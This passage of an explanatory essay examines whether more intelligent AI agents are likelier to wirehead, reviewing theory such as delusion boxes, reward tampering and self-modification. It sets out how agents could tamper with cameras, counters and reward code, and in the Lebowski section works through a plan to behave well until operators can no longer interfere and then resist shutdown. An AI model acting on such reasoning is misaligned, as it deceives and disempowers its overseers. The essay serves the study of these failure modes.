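# Does greater intelligence make an agent more or less likely to wirehead? Theory, human evidence and trained AI systems

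## What wireheading means and what is in dispute

Wireheading means taking control of one's own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was there to reward. The idea goes back to experiments at McGill University. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) found that rats would keep pressing a lever when the only reward was a short pulse of electric current to the brain. In Olds's own account, reprinted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), the first rat in the lever box pressed about once every five seconds for half an hour. When the experimenter cut the current, it pressed about seven more times and fell asleep. No rat died in those first experiments (The Next Web, 2021), though many retellings say the rats starved at the lever. Some later experiments did seem to show that the habit could kill.

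The word "wirehead" comes from science fiction. Larry Niven's novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969) features people who run electric current into their brains' pleasure centres, and Spider Robinson's novel *Mindkiller* (1982) takes up the same theme. Yudkowsky (2001) credited both stories when he applied the word to machines in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, an early book-length proposal for building safe AI. His glossary defines a "wirehead AI" as one that has replaced its goal with the indicator of success. The same entry describes a "wirehead fallacy", the belief that any sufficiently intelligent being must value pleasure above all else, so the dispute over intelligence and wireheading dates back to at least 2001.

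### Learning from a reward signal

Suppose a cleaning robot is scored using a ceiling camera and a small program. Every second, the camera photographs the room, the program counts the patches of dirt in the picture, and the robot receives the negative of that count as its score. Seven patches give −7, and a spotless floor gives 0, the best possible score. This score is the robot's reward signal. Whatever produces the reward signal is the grader, which is the counting program here but can be a person or another AI model in other cases.

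Reinforcement learning is training in which behaviour followed by a high score becomes more likely. The robot has a policy, a rule that picks the next action based on what it has observed so far. In modern systems the policy is usually a trained neural network. Suppose the robot turns left, lowers its brush and crosses a muddy patch, and the score rises from −7 to −6. Credit assignment is the step that determines which of those actions to strengthen. It may wrongly give the left turn some of the credit that belongs to the brush.

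A robot can learn from its score in two broad ways. In model-free learning, it records only which actions have scored well in which situations. A model-free robot could pick up the habit of hanging a cloth over the lens, but only after it had covered the lens by accident and received a perfect score. In model-based learning, the robot learns how the world works and plans with that knowledge. A model-based robot could work out, without ever having touched the camera, that a covered lens produces a picture with no dirt in it.

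The usual formal goal is a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) add to this framework a distinction between the reward the designers intend and the reward the agent observes. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) write the intended reward as $R^*(s)$, where $s$ is the true state of the world, and the implemented reward as $\tilde{R}(o)$, where $o$ is an observation. For the robot, $s$ is the room and $o$ is the photograph. The two rewards agree as long as the photograph shows the room accurately. Training uses only $\tilde{R}(o)$, so it cannot penalize a robot that improves the photograph but leaves the room dirty.

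### The border with other reward hacking

Reward hacking is getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend. Wireheading is a type of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with how its reward is measured, computed or delivered. Everitt and colleagues call this reward tampering. They exclude "gaming" a reward function, where the agent exploits a fault in what the function rewards but does not interfere with the scoring process.

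Suppose the designers had given the robot one point for every patch of dirt it removed. The robot could then tip out its own dustbin, sweep up the mess and repeat. The designers chose a bad score, but the camera works and the program counts and reports the points correctly. If the robot instead finds its score in memory and replaces it with a higher one, that is wireheading on any definition. Some writers place covering the camera between these two cases. AISafety.info's introductory article *What is "wireheading"?* describes something reaching into the agent's head and turning up a counter, which fits editing the score better than covering the camera. *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (Yampolskiy, 2014) calls manipulating one's own senses "indirect" wireheading.

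Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, count both as wireheading and sort the cases by the part of the machinery that the agent gets at. Applied to the robot, their taxonomy looks like this:

| What the agent interferes with | What the cleaning robot might do |
|---|---|
| The reward signal | Overwrite the stored score |
| The reward function | Rewrite the counting program so that every picture earns the maximum |
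| The observation | Cover the lens |
| The process that produces observations | Alter the camera so that any room comes out as a picture of clean floor |
| The belief | Edit its own record of how clean the room is |
| The process that updates beliefs | Change its reasoning so that any evidence counts as evidence of a clean room |

Which of these tricks would raise the robot's score depends on how its designers calculate it. If the reward came directly from the true state of the room, covering the lens would gain the robot nothing, but in practice a reward always depends on some observation, so covering the lens works. Designers could instead score the robot on what it believes about the room. Covering the lens would then no longer help, because failing to see dirt is no reason to believe it has gone. But the belief is stored in memory, which a sufficiently sophisticated robot could edit.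 Majha and colleagues classify the dustbin kind of trick as "specification gaming", outside the taxonomy, and conjecture that wireheading and specification gaming together cover every way an agent's goals can differ from its designers'.

In *Defining AI wireheading*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that controls the weather and earns reward for raising air pressure. It wireheads if it rewrites its internal reward counter, tampers with the wire that feeds the counter, or threatens the people who decide what signal the wire carries. It also wireheads if it seizes the world's barometers and sets them to read high, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would also raise the pressure. Nobody would want that, but Armstrong does not count it as wireheading, because the AI has changed the atmosphere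 itself, on the same scale as the goal.

His definition follows from this difference in scale. An agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a *narrow measurement channel* that is meant to measure the goal, so that the channel no longer does so. The camera, the counting program and the stored score are all narrow compared with a room, so interfering with any of them counts as wireheading, while tipping out the dustbin does not.

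"Narrow" is a matter of degree, as Armstrong admits. If the domes around the barometers grow until they merge into one dome over the planet, a clear case of wireheading gradually becomes a clear case of something else. (A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that no reasonably simple goal would lead an AI to build the medium-sized domes, so the gradual series may never come up.) Similarly, if the cleaning robot drags the sofa in front of the camera, that looks like wireheading, and if it sweeps dirt behind a sofa that was already there, that looks more like exploiting a badly placed camera, but it is hard to say where one becomes the other.

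The size of the agent's world also matters. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a trained agent ran up its score by circling through the same few targets and never finished the course. Armstrong thinks this is probably not wireheading, because hitting targets is most of what there is to do in that game. He would be more willing to call it wireheading if an agent found a similar loop in a city-building game, where the score stands for budgets, population and much else. The designers' purpose matters too, because if they want only a high score, by whatever means, the agent has nothing to subvert.

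Interference can also be beneficial. Majha and colleagues concede that their definition may include a few cases in which an agent corrects its designers' mistakes. For example, a robot that wipes a smeared lens alters the process that produces its observations, but makes its photographs more accurate. Under Armstrong's definition this is not wireheading, because the channel still measures the goal, and that seems the better classification.

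Another commenter on Armstrong's post doubted that wireheading was worth distinguishing from other reward hacking, because every kind has the same remedy, a reward that matches the real goal. Africa and Ting disagree. They argue that a designer who has written a bad score needs to write a better one, but that even a perfect score does not prevent wireheading. Preventing it requires a system in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot come to control it. The distinction also matters when interpreting evidence, because finding that more capable systems exploit badly written scores more often would not show that they would take control of the scoring mechanism when they could.

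### Access, knowledge and inclination

In this dispute, "intelligence" means skill at prediction and planning, and doesn't include wisdom or good values. Everitt and colleagues similarly describe growing capability as getting better, in new and complex environments, at planning and at predicting what would happen if things were different.

An agent that wireheads on purpose must be able to access its reward signal, must know that it can, and must want to. Greater intelligence affects each of these conditions differently, and much of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish them.

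Access depends partly on the design. Eurisko, a program that Doug Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules of thumb, recorded which rules had contributed to good results. One rule that arose in the program earned a very high rating just by finding highly rated rules and adding itself to the list of those that had proposed them. Lenat responded by moving the scoring code out of the program's reach. Yampolskiy expects this sort of separation to work for systems below human ability but to fail for far more capable ones, which could break the protection, get round it through a third party or put pressure on the designers. Designers sometimes provide the access themselves. In one of the set-ups that Africa and Ting studied, a language model graded its own answers and received the grade as its reward. If the safeguards stay the same, though, a better planner can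 gain more access.

More intelligent agents are more likely to know about an opportunity to wirehead, almost by definition, since knowing about it only has to mean that the agent's predictions include it. Majha and colleagues put simulated planning agents into small grid worlds in which one tile would corrupt the reward. Agents with limited computing power did not always find the opportunity, while those that planned far enough ahead took it consistently. These agents were built to maximise reward, so the result is evidence about whether they find the tile, not about whether a different sort of agent would want it. An agent can also wirehead without knowing about the opportunity beforehand. The rats at McGill did not understand electrodes, and a model-free robot can learn to cover its camera without any idea of why this increases its reward.

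The serious dispute is about inclination. Everitt and colleagues ask whether sufficiently capable reinforcement learning agents will always find ways to shortcut their reward signal. On their account, an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper, meaning a goal it pursues as a means to something else, if it can tamper and doing so raises its observed reward. This is enough for the agents they study, because they define a reinforcement learning agent as one that optimises a reward signal, but it does not settle what to expect of an agent that cares about something else. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* distinguishes agents whose only goal is expected reward, which may hijack it, from agents whose utility function (a rule that ranks outcomes by how much the agent values them) attaches value to states of affairs. If the robot's utility function ranks rooms by their cleanliness, a high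 score in a filthy room is worth nothing to it. Such an agent also has grounds for goal preservation, the tendency to protect its present goals from change, because changed goals would serve the present ones badly.

Training does not necessarily produce either kind of agent. A robot trained on a score might come to care about the score, clean rooms, or some habit that happened to go with both. It might also be reward-seeking, meaning that its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, whether or not it cheats. For example, a robot that scrubs hardest in the middle of the camera's view because it expects a higher score for doing so is reward-seeking, even though it hasn't tampered with anything.

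Writers on both sides appeal to human addiction. The comparison requires distinguishing between trying a drug and being dependent on it, which clinically means using it compulsively despite harm.

Yampolskiy found that many people expected sufficiently capable machines to refuse to wirehead, and himself judged the problem unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain capacity. There are three main answers to how inclination, together with access and knowledge, changes as intelligence grows:

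- Wireheading becomes more likely, because an agent that cares about its reward gets better at finding the most direct way to it, as Majha and colleagues expect.
- Wireheading becomes less likely, because an agent that cares about the world foresees what a captured signal would cost it, much as Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, foresees what becoming a methamphetamine addict would cost him.
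- Wireheading becomes more likely and then less, because an agent grows clever enough to seize the signal before it grows clever enough to see why it should not.

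## Agents built to maximise a reward signal

The argument that intelligence leads to wireheading is strongest for an agent whose only goal is a high reward, because controlling the reward signal would give it exactly what it wants. *AIXIjs* (2017), which describes a software demonstration of idealised learning agents, calls wireheading "almost by definition" the most rational course for a learner that wants to maximise its rewards. This does not settle how sure the agent must be that it can gain control of the signal, or what it would do afterwards.

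### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies agents modelled on AIXI, an idealised learner that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and discards those that conflict with what it has seen so far. It gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length, and takes the action with the highest expected value across the remaining programs. No real computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to study learning and planning without any limit on computing power. This makes it a natural model for studying how extremely intelligent agents might behave.

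The agents choose actions by this rule, where $h$ is the history so far, $a$ an action and $o$ the next observation:

$$v(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v(hao), \qquad v(h)=w\,u(h)+\max_{a}v(ha)$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability the agent gives to each observation, $u$ is its utility function, and $w$ is the weight it puts on each time step. The agent averages over what it might observe, adds up the utility it expects at each step, and assumes it will keep choosing the best action. Changing $u$ and $w$ changes the agent's goals but not how well it predicts and plans, so Ring and Orseau could compare four equally intelligent agents with different goals.

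They gave each agent a delusion box, a device that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At every step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a program to the box. The world responds with an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the output. At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged. For the cleaning robot, the box could turn every photograph of the room into one of a spotless floor.

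| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward, between 0 and 1, that arrives as part of each observation | Sets the reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Feeds itself the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Makes its observations predictable |
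| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible worlds as it can | Avoids constant use |

The knowledge-seeking agent resists the box because it gains most from observations that surprise it. The box can only output what the agent's own program tells it to, so once the agent knows that the box exists, it learns nothing more about the outside world from the output. To learn more, it has to receive the real observations. Ring and Orseau argue only that the agent won't use the box consistently, so it might still use it occasionally. Their argument covers a version of the agent that already knows its true environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly. They present these claims as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than as theorems with full proofs.

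Giving an agent a goal instead of a reward doesn't prevent wireheading if the goal refers only to the agent's own inputs. The goal-seeking agent gets utility from reaching a goal, not from reward, but its designers defined the goal as a pattern in its observations. That utility halves with each step of delay. If producing the pattern by honest work would take ten steps and faking it with the box would take at least four, the agent uses the box once it puts the probability that the box exists above 1 in 64.

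### How sure the agent must be

Ring and Orseau also worked out a point by which the reinforcement-learning agent will have started using the box. Let $P$ be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step it expects to earn without the box.

Suppose the agent programs the box to output a reward of 1. If the box exists, the agent receives 1 at every step, and if it doesn't, the agent receives at least 0. Trying the box is therefore worth at least $P$ per step. Now suppose it leaves the box alone. If the box exists, it earns $\bar r$, and if there is no box, it earns at most 1. Honest work is therefore worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. Using the box is certainly better when

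$$P > P\bar r + 1 - P, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

An agent that earns no reward by honest means ($\bar r=0$) uses the box once it is more than 50% sure that the box exists. The threshold rises to about 67% at $\bar r=0.5$ and about 91% at $\bar r=0.9$.

Greater intelligence affects both sides of this inequality. If there is a box to find, a better learner will tend to become surer of it, which raises $P$. A robot that is better at cleaning gets more reward from cleaning, which raises $\bar r$ and with it the threshold. But the threshold stays below 1 as long as cleaning yields less than the maximum reward, as it will in any real room because dirt keeps arriving. Skill at cleaning can therefore delay the switch to the box but can't prevent it once the agent is nearly certain of the box. For example, an agent that is 99.9% sure of the box will use it even if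 it averages 0.998 by cleaning.

The agent may well switch before the threshold, because the derivation favours honest work. It assumes that a failed attempt to use the box earns nothing and that honest work in a world without a box earns a perfect score. If honest work earns $\bar r$ whether or not there is a box, the agent compares $P$ with $\bar r$, and a middling worker with $\bar r=0.5$ switches at 50% rather than 67%. If the robot can try the box without losing any reward, by sending out a program while it goes on sweeping, any probability above zero is enough.

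The size of the available reward also matters. Ring and Orseau cap the reward at 1, so an agent that does its task well is never far below the maximum. In the *AIXIjs* demonstration, an agent that steps on a particular tile can alter its sensors so that every later reward reads about $10^{16}$, roughly the largest whole number that the programming language handles safely. An agent legitimately earning 100 points per step should try to reach that tile even if it thought the chance of success was one in ten trillion. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a similar formal result. It assumes that rewiring the reward yields more than any legitimate reward, and proves that the optimal policy is to rewire. The proof is short because the assumption is close to the conclusion.

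The weakest part of the case is how the agent learns about the box. In a footnote, Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored its environment and that $P$ is as high as the argument requires. Even AIXI might not explore enough to meet this assumption. Theorists once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reviews results showing that it can fail if it starts with a bad prior (its initial beliefs). For example, a robot that starts out convinced that touching its camera would be a disaster may never touch it, and so never learn otherwise. Deliberate exploration helps, so learning about the box takes some willingness to experiment as well as computing power.

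### Working out what the reward refers to

Ring and Orseau wrote the pursuit of reward into their agent's utility function. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an agent that must instead infer its goal from its reward. They argue that this agent will probably still end up pursuing the reward signal, even though it could conclude that the reward stands for something else, such as a clean room.

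Their example begins with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which always correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The designers have made no mistake about what to reward. But two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far:

- The reward equals the number on the box.
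- The reward equals the number that the camera sees.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is far from the agent's own computation and the camera is near it. The cleaning robot gets points for a clean floor under the distal model, and for a photograph showing a clean floor under the proximal model.

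An agent that plans far ahead has good reason to find out which model is right. In The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, Cohen and Hutter describe an experiment in which the agent puts a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. The agent then receives the number on the paper as its reward, as the proximal model predicts and the distal model does not. Every reward reaches the agent through the signal, so no experiment can contradict the proximal model.

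An interviewer on Hear This Idea suggested holding up the paper during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the designers would need some way to tell it, such as a button. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model that also fits all the evidence, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. He thought it worth investigating whether enough such exercises could make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would never take it seriously.

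The argument depends on six assumptions, which Cohen defends in his essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. One is that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about its environment, including where its reward comes from, at least as well as a human would. The main objection is that a trained agent may never form hypotheses about where its reward comes from, because it isn't trying to get reward. For example, an agent trained to play chess might aim only to win.

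Cohen grants that this could be true of chess, but he considers an agent that must do well at a long series of unfamiliar video games, playing each one 50 times. In its first few attempts at a new game, the agent has to learn from the score alone what counts as success. It must test ideas about what raises the score and then do whatever raises it. Cohen regards this as deliberately maximising reward, and he expects an agent that has learned the strategy in new games to find that it works elsewhere. He also thinks it implausible that an agent could become far better than any human at collecting reward without trying to.

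This reply is more convincing about what the agent will think of than about what it will want. A person playing a new game also watches the score to learn what the game is about, but may have no interest in raising it by editing the game's memory. Until there is a chance to cheat, that person and a pure score-maximiser could play identically, so good performance doesn't show which of them an agent resembles. The agent could also interpret the experiment with the paper differently. It could conclude that its reward usually matches the number on the box and that the paper made it inaccurate, just as someone who finds a thermometer in a cup of tea doesn't take the reading as the air temperature. The agent in the argument can't draw that conclusion, because it chooses its actions to maximise the reward it predicts and has no other standard by which to call a reward misleading. The AI researcher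 Alex Turner denies that training generally produces agents like that.

Another assumption is that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. If one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only five rewards remain, testing them is a waste of time. If both are plausible, the test has little downside and the agent has a long future, it should run the test. Cohen has designed a theoretical pessimistic agent that breaks this assumption. It judges each plan by the worst result that any of its plausible models predicts, so anything very new looks like a bad idea. He expects normal progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that satisfy the assumption.

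The agent must also start without a strong bias against the proximal model. Chess is again an exception. The theory that the world is a chessboard and winning gives reward is much simpler than one that includes a planet, a computer that simulates chess, and a memory cell that records who won. A chess program could therefore play far better than any human without ever considering that its reward comes from a memory cell. An agent that does useful work in the real world already needs to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Cohen adds that an agent that dismissed such a reasonable hypothesis without evidence would probably be dogmatic about other things too, and therefore less capable. If he is right, the risk of wireheading depends on how broadly an agent understands the world rather than on its skill in one narrow field.

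The test also has to be possible and cheap. It isn't cheap for an agent that cares only about its next few rewards, because the experiment would use up much of the time that matters to it. It isn't possible for an agent that has stopped receiving rewards and knows it. Cohen's essay concedes that the original argument should have listed the possibility of a test as a separate assumption. An agent that couldn't run the test would keep some belief in both models and try to satisfy both. It would put a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, and it would also work to raise the number on the box. (Other designs aim to remove the incentive to tamper altogether, as Everitt and colleagues describe.)

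The last two assumptions are that an agent with enough different actions available can probably gain control over the supply of its reward, and that a sufficiently advanced agent will beat a less capable one in a contest if winning is possible. Both concern what an agent can do rather than what it is inclined to do. Cohen and his co-authors need them to conclude that such an agent would be catastrophic for humanity, but an agent could tamper with its camera on a small scale even if both were false.

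Cohen's essay gives deliberately optimistic odds that these assumptions fail. Among very advanced agents whose developers aren't trying to avoid the problem, it gives a 40% chance that at least two fifths violate the assumption about rational planning, and a 30% chance that at least three tenths violate the assumption that tests sacrifice little reward. It gives only a 10% chance that every such agent violates at least one of the six assumptions. These figures are one researcher's judgement, and he makes too little allowance for the doubt about motives raised by the video-game example.

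### The "Lebowski theorem"

If capturing the signal is so rewarding, a very intelligent agent might do nothing else. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach proposed this in a 2018 tweet, which *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence* describes as tongue-in-cheek. He claimed that no superintelligent AI will bother with a task "harder than hacking its reward function", and named the idea after *The Big Lebowski*, a film with a famously idle hero. He was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry about a powerful machine that fixates on making paperclips. On Bach's view, such a machine would have no reason to make paperclips if it could just give itself the reward.

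Despite its name, this is a conjecture, and it has an unstated premise that the agent cares about the signal. If a machine wants paperclips to exist, hacking its reward function won't produce them, however easy the hack is. The conjecture also assumes that difficulty is a reason not to do something. People dislike effort, but a reward-maximiser will avoid it only if effort lowers its reward. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen points out that humans intuitively feel that spending energy is bad, and that it isn't clear how anyone would build that into an agent.

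Even an agent that cares about the reward signal has to keep receiving it. Ring and Orseau show why in the second half of their paper, where the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. They introduce a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its original code is intact and 0 if it isn't. They then compare it with a reward agent that has a delusion box, in a simple case where the only danger is that the environment may replace the agent with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output a reward of 0.

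The reward agent can use the box to receive a reward of 1 at every step while its code is intact, but it receives 0 if the environment replaces that code. The survival agent's utility function assigns the same values, so the two agents have the same best policy. The argument assumes that the agent can fake its reward while still receiving accurate information about the world, including any dangers. Ring and Orseau prove the result only for agents that already know their environment, but they expect reward agents in the real world to behave in much the same way. On this account, an agent that has captured its reward signal still has the demanding task of staying in existence.

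Suppose an agent cares about its next 1,000 steps and earns a reward of 0.9 per step honestly, for a total of 900. If it hacks its reward at once, it gets 1 per step, but its operators notice after ten steps and switch it off, so its total is 10.

| Plan | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Hack at once, switched off after 10 steps | 10 |
| Work honestly for all 1,000 steps | 900 |
| Work honestly for 200 steps while securing the signal, then hack for 800 | 980 |

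The easy hack is by far the worst plan. The best plan, if the agent can manage it, is to behave well until the operators can no longer interfere. If the agent cared only about the next ten steps, the easy hack would earn 10 and honest work 9, and Bach's prediction would be right. His conjecture therefore fits short-sighted agents better than the far-sighted ones it was meant for.

The interviewers on Hear This Idea put a version of Bach's argument to Cohen, asking whether an agent clever enough to take over the world couldn't more easily change a line of its own code. Cohen answered that it might do that as well, but that this would not be enough, because people would notice and shut the agent down. In The Conversation, he and Hutter argue that such an agent would always have a use for more energy, since it could always do a little more to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and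 people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* states that if being off means zero reward from then on, the optimal policy resists shutdown whenever carrying on has any higher value.

The Lebowski theorem could still hold if "hacking the reward function" includes all this protective work. But it would then no longer predict an idle machine, and Bostrom's worry would apply again, with the machine guarding its reward signal instead of making paperclips.

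### Wireheading by mistake

Yampolskiy had little doubt that simple reward-driven systems would wirehead. He was more interested in agents that can tell a goal from the measure of it. Researchers who expected such agents not to wirehead often illustrated this with a thought experiment from Yudkowsky. If someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he refuses it, because he doesn't want people to die and knows the pill would lead him to kill them. The same reasoning underlies the idea that agents will preserve their goals. Yampolskiy concluded that the problem remained unsolved, partly because he doubted this argument and partly because he doubted the safeguards others had proposed.

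He thought several of the safeguards would weaken as agents became more capable. For example, competition would work against wireheading among many machines of human level or below, because those that wirehead would stagnate and lose out to those that don't, but a superintelligent machine might have no rivals. Another proposal would let an agent edit its reward function but make every edit expire after a short time. An agent could get round that by making one temporary edit after another.

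Yampolskiy objects to the Gandhi argument on the grounds that Gandhi knows what the pill does. An agent that comes across an unfamiliar pill has to predict its effects, and no agent can predict the world perfectly. Suppose an agent judges changes to its own reward function with 99% accuracy, which Yampolskiy considers superhuman. If its errors are independent, its chance of making 100 such decisions without a mistake is about 37%, and its chance of making 1,000 without a mistake is less than 1 in 20,000. Yampolskiy imagines a machine that makes trillions of decisions per second and so goes wrong as soon as it is turned on.

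That argument is too pessimistic. Few of those decisions would be about changing the reward function, many errors would be harmless, and a cautious agent could leave its reward function alone whenever it was unsure. But the argument does show that wanting to avoid wireheading isn't enough. The expected number of mistakes is the error rate multiplied by the number of risky changes the agent makes. More intelligence should lower the error rate, but it could also lead an agent to redesign itself more often, so it isn't obvious whether the total would rise or fall.

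Yampolskiy gives one further reason, which doesn't depend on mistakes. An agent that fully understands its own design might realise that its overall purpose is to fulfil goals, whatever they are. It could then replace its goal with an easier one. But understanding this would give the agent no reason to switch unless it already valued fulfilling goals regardless of what they were.

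## Agents that value outcomes in the world

An agent that wants something other than a high score has a reason not to change its goals, because if it did, it would stop working towards what it wants now. This is the strongest argument that intelligence protects against wireheading, because an agent that predicts its own future more accurately can see more clearly what it would lose by tampering.

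### Judging a change by present goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost all self-improving systems would come to protect their utility functions from modification and their means of measuring utility from corruption. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, it would destroy the books it now wants to keep.

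In the same lecture, Omohundro applied the idea to a chess robot with an internal register of games won. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, it can increase that number without playing chess. Omohundro compared this to a rat pressing its lever or an alcoholic taking a drink. If the robot's utility instead depends on what actually happens in its games, changing the register doesn't increase its utility.

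Suppose a machine makes 100 useful items a year, counts them, and has ten years of work ahead of it. It discovers that it can set the counter to a million, after which it would have no reason to make anything.

| Choice | Useful items made | Final counter reading |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Set the counter and stop | 0 | 1,000,000 |

A machine that wants useful items keeps working, because working produces 1,000 items and tampering produces none. If it wanted a high reading instead, it would tamper, because that gives a reading of 1,000,000 rather than 1,000. Both machines can predict every number in the table, so they differ in their goals rather than their intelligence. The machine that wants items may know that it would be perfectly satisfied after resetting the counter, but its present goal gives no weight to being satisfied, so offering it a reading of a billion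 instead of a million wouldn't change its choice.

Yudkowsky's Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to murder people for the same reason, even if he is sure he would be glad of each murder afterwards. The article *Preference stability* applies this reasoning to a machine that always does whatever it expects to produce the most paperclips. The machine won't make itself stop wanting paperclips, because its later self would then produce fewer of them. The argument holds only if the machine chooses actions by their consequences and understands how its code affects the world.

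A wireheading pill would do less harm than the pill offered to Gandhi, because it would leave the world without a campaigner for peace but wouldn't add a murderer. So the more an agent still expects to achieve, the stronger its reason to refuse. If the machine in the example had permanently run out of raw materials, it would produce no more items either way, and it would have no reason to prefer an accurate counter.

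Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation. An agent might change its utility function if the function refers to itself, for instance by valuing the time during which its stored copy is set to zero. It might also trim a utility function that takes up a lot of storage. And an agent in a conflict might benefit from giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and letting its opponents see this desire to deter attacks. Only the self-referring function resembles wireheading, and designers are unlikely to choose it.

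*AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's thesis, finds strong evidence that an AI of a generic design *could* end up with such drives, but holds that the claim that it very likely *would* needs more assumptions. For wireheading, the most important assumption is that the agent has a goal about the world, which training may or may not give it.

### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

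In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized Omohundro's argument. At each step in their model, an agent chooses both an ordinary action and the utility function it will have at the next step. It can keep its current utility function or install any other.

They compare three agents, which they call hedonistic, ignorant and realistic. Each adds up the utility it expects from now on, with later steps counting for less:

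$$\text{Hedonistic: }\ \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\qquad\qquad \text{Ignorant and realistic: }\ \sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)$$

Here $t$ is the present step, $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, $u_t$ is the agent's utility function at step $t$, with values between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant and realistic agents both use their current utility function but predict their own behaviour differently.

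| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects its later actions to follow | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Either its present or its future policy | Rewrites its goal |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy, whatever it changes | Has no preference either way |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Whatever policy the change would give it | Makes only harmless changes |

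The hedonistic agent's best plan is to install a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. This gives it the highest possible total, $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 if $\gamma=0.9$. In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. It finds a bug that lets it submit a command instead of a move, and uses the command to set its utility to "return 1". After that, it only has to stop anyone from changing the function back.

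The ignorant agent doesn't want to rewrite its goal, but sees no harm in doing so. An ignorant version of the item-making machine would expect to make 1,000 items whether or not it reset its counter, so it might reset the counter for no reason. It could also damage its own circuits without realising that this would affect its work.

The realistic agent predicts that it would stop working if it changed the counter, so it leaves the counter alone. To prove the general result, suppose an optimal agent gave itself a new policy that would act worse, by its original utility function, after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the new policy has a lower expected value than the old one, and an optimal agent would not choose it. Every optimal policy for a realistic agent therefore avoids such modifications. The proof assumes that the agent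 knows what each modification would do, and Everitt and colleagues admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by their original goals.

Better prediction can help an ignorant agent, provided that the agent also uses its predictions when it compares plans. It can't help a hedonistic agent, which already knows what will happen and likes it. Intelligence therefore protects only agents that score the future with their present goals. (The 2016 paper reserves the word "wireheading" for interference with evidence or reward from outside, and calls the hedonistic agent's trick self-modification. The taxonomy of Majha and colleagues counts both as wireheading.)

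Realistic agents also have drawbacks. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, the agents will resist correction for the same reason that they refuse to wirehead. Agents that are supposed to learn their goal gradually may modify themselves to stop learning. Realistic agents may also stop exploring, since exploration usually reduces utility in the short run.

The result shows that the agent won't change its utility function, but it doesn't rule out that the agent will change the function's input. A realistic chess agent whose utility depends on the reported result could still alter the chess program to report a win.

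### The reward function and its inputs

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues treat tampering with the reward function and tampering with its inputs as separate problems with separate solutions. The cleaning robot tampers with the function if it rewrites the counting program, and with the inputs if it covers the lens.

They analyse both using causal influence diagrams, which show actions, states of the world and rewards as points joined by arrows of cause and effect. An agent can have an incentive to tamper with something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward it is trying to maximise. Such a path doesn't prove that the agent has the incentive. Designers therefore need to choose an objective that removes the unwanted paths.

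Their main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

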